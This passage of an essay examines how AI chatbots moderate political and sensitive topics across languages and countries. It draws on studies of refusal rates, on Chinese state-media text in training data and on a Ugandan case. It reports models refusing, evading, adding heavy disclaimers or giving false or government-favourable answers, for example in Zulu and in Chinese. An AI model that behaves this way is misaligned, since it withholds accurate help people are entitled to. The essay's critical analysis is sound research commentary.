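The Board does not claim to know the cause. Board member Nicolas Suzor writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that insufficient checking by companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. The legal scholar Clay Calvert accepts the findings in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) but considers the cause an unresolved "black-box issue". Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment on the research and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

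### Changing the user's language and location

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied what the Board had held constant. They wrote 1,118 sensitive statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and general dangers, and translated them into 13 languages. They sent a selection to 15 models and collected more than 700,000 replies. For models that run on a company's servers, they used virtual private networks to make the requests appear to come from 12 countries, including India, South Africa and Egypt.

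The study counted two kinds of moderation. Hard moderation is an outright refusal, while soft moderation covers evasive answers, heavy disclaimers, missing details and false information. Together they affected 33.8% of replies in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. Zulu had the most soft moderation, at 24.9%, and German had the most outright refusals.

The researchers suspect that models give vaguer answers in Zulu because they were trained on too little Zulu to identify what is offensive, and so answer cautiously. Restrictive laws are a poor explanation, since most Zulu speakers live in South Africa, which the study lists as free. If the researchers are right, the vagueness comes from limited training data and the developer's caution rather than any government request.

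The evidence on location is weaker. Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but only three of the eight online models worked there. One of the three was Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most heavily moderated model in the study, so the mix of models could explain the difference. A comparison within one model is more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of replies to German political statements when the requests came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and 29% when they came from Brazil. But the researchers did not repeat each query, and they drew half the statements at random, so requests from the three countries may not have used the same set.

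A moderated reply isn't always worse. When a user wrote that gay people are a burden to society, Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed and defended equal respect. Lipphardt and colleagues counted this as soft moderation because the model did not go along with the user, but it was a good answer by human rights standards. Their moderation rates therefore measure how often a model resists or avoids what a user wants, not whether it was right to do so.

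### State media in the training data

Neither study looked at where a model's political leanings come from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces one way Chinese newspapers influence chatbot answers.

They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 more from an official study app. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

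A developer could not remove this material just by blocking government websites, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other sites, where readers and software are less likely to recognise the source.

To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, extra training on it. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. This is the best causal evidence in the three studies, though it comes from a small model whose original training included little Chinese.

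For commercial models, Waight and colleagues had to rely on comparisons between languages. They asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English, and human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs. This doesn't prove that state media caused the gap, because Chinese speakers might write more warmly about China than English speakers do.

The researchers also compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English. The comparison leaves out widely shared languages such as Arabic, and because English is the baseline, it gives no estimate for a Ugandan who writes in English. Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the main tests on newer models and found a correlation of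 −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, so the problem persists.

### How a government's rules reach a foreign model

These findings make "developer norms" too simple a description of what users get. OpenAI can publish a rule about objectivity and still release a model whose answers are partly shaped by training on text from a state newspaper. Training the model to avoid dangerous answers can also have the unintended effect of making it avoid answers that might offend kings.

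The studies probably found effects with different causes. The Board asked only in English, so Thai state media is unlikely to explain the refusals about Thailand's king. English-language reports of people going to prison for insulting him, combined with training to avoid harm, seem a better explanation. The Nature study found that models answered questions more favourably in one language than another, a difference that a test counting only refusals would miss.

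Law can also shape a chatbot's answers directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies in China to restrict politically sensitive content. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, which tested 14 models in the UN's six official languages, found that censorship was mostly tailored to audiences in the developer's home country. A user in Africa who switches from an American model to a Chinese one may therefore get a different set of omissions.

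But developers still have a good deal of control, since GPT-5.2 treated both groups of jurisdictions almost alike and Google's two Gemini models behaved very differently from each other. A state's norms may enter a model by accident, but if the developer knows about them and releases the model anyway, it is fair to hold the developer responsible for the result.

### Who decides what counts as incitement

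Companies have good reason to be careful about protests and ethnic conflict, because assistants can write persuasive hate speech as easily as protest leaflets. During Ethiopia's war in Tigray, critics accused Facebook of allowing the spread of posts that incited violence. But governments also call ordinary dissent "incitement".

Faith Mpara, a technology policy specialist quoted in ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern*, says that global safety policies often rest on Western ideas of harmful content, so models may wrongly flag legitimate African politics. "Who defines what constitutes 'disinformation' or 'incitement' matters", she argues, because enforcement can easily become censorship. She adds that far less has been written online about the Tigray conflict, or Nigeria's #EndSARS protests against police brutality, than about comparable Western events. A model trained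 on little text about #EndSARS will be worse at distinguishing a demand for police reform from a call to attack the police.

Testimony Akinkunmi, who works on compliance, says in the same article that the rules governing AI in most African countries are often terms of service "drafted in California or Stockholm". He thinks fear of governments also shapes those rules. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months in 2021, and a company that remembers this may make its product more cautious before any official complains. Ahmed Inuwa Sanni, founder of Locally Led Development, cautions against blaming government pressure alone, since safety measures and a shortage of good African data also contribute. He wants policymakers to require transparency and independent oversight instead of regulating opinions.

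The Covenant's definition is narrower than the ones most governments or companies use. It requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. A flyer accusing the Nigerian police of killing protesters would not meet that definition, even if it angered the police. To apply the definition well in Hausa or Tigrinya, a company will have to hire people who know the language and the politics.

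### A question from Uganda

Suppose a 19-year-old man in Kampala asks a free assistant whether being attracted to men means he is ill, and whether he should tell his parents. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes gay sex with life imprisonment, or death in some cases, and "promotion of homosexuality" with up to 20 years in prison. The Constitutional Court upheld most of the Act in 2024. Afrobarometer surveys have found that more than nine in ten Ugandans would object to having a gay neighbour.

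An assistant that followed Ugandan law would tell him what the Act punishes, which he badly needs to know. It is unclear whether telling him that he isn't ill would count as promotion, so a cautious company might not let its assistant say so. An assistant that followed majority opinion would probably go further and tell him to change. Either approach keeps the service legal for everyone else in Uganda, but he may get a false medical answer, or none, and look for a "cure".

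Under OpenAI's published rules, ChatGPT should give him the same facts wherever he is. It should tell him that homosexuality is not an illness, explain the law and help him think about how his parents might react. The rules are less clear if he then asks whether homosexuality is wrong. ChatGPT could describe the range of religious and moral views or treat it as a matter of basic rights, and the slavery example doesn't settle which it should do. Anthropic leaves even more to Claude's judgment. Either way, a foreign company decides, and neither he nor the Ugandans who disagree with him have a say in the decision.

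The human rights answer is firmer. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee found, in a case against Australia, that a ban on private gay sex between adults violated the Covenant. Uganda joined the Covenant the following year. An assistant that followed this standard would answer his questions fully and could also help him write an argument against the Act. But the Ugandan government, which has blocked Facebook since 2021, might then treat the company as a lawbreaker and block the assistant too. Nurses and teachers who had never asked about homosexuality would lose a free source of help, and many Ugandans would say that a committee in Geneva had overruled their parliament.

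OpenAI's rules and human rights standards lead to almost the same answer to his private question, and that answer seems clearly better than a refusal. The majority loses nothing when he learns that he isn't ill. A flyer against the Act is a harder case, because publishing it could send him to prison and cause other people to lose the service. Even then, a blunt warning about the law would respect him more than a refusal, and he has more information about his own situation than the model does.

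OpenAI promises to label anything it removes for legal reasons, but a notice that ChatGPT has left out information about homosexuality could expose a user who shares a phone. Whichever standard the company follows, the assistant should tell the user early on how to keep the conversation private.
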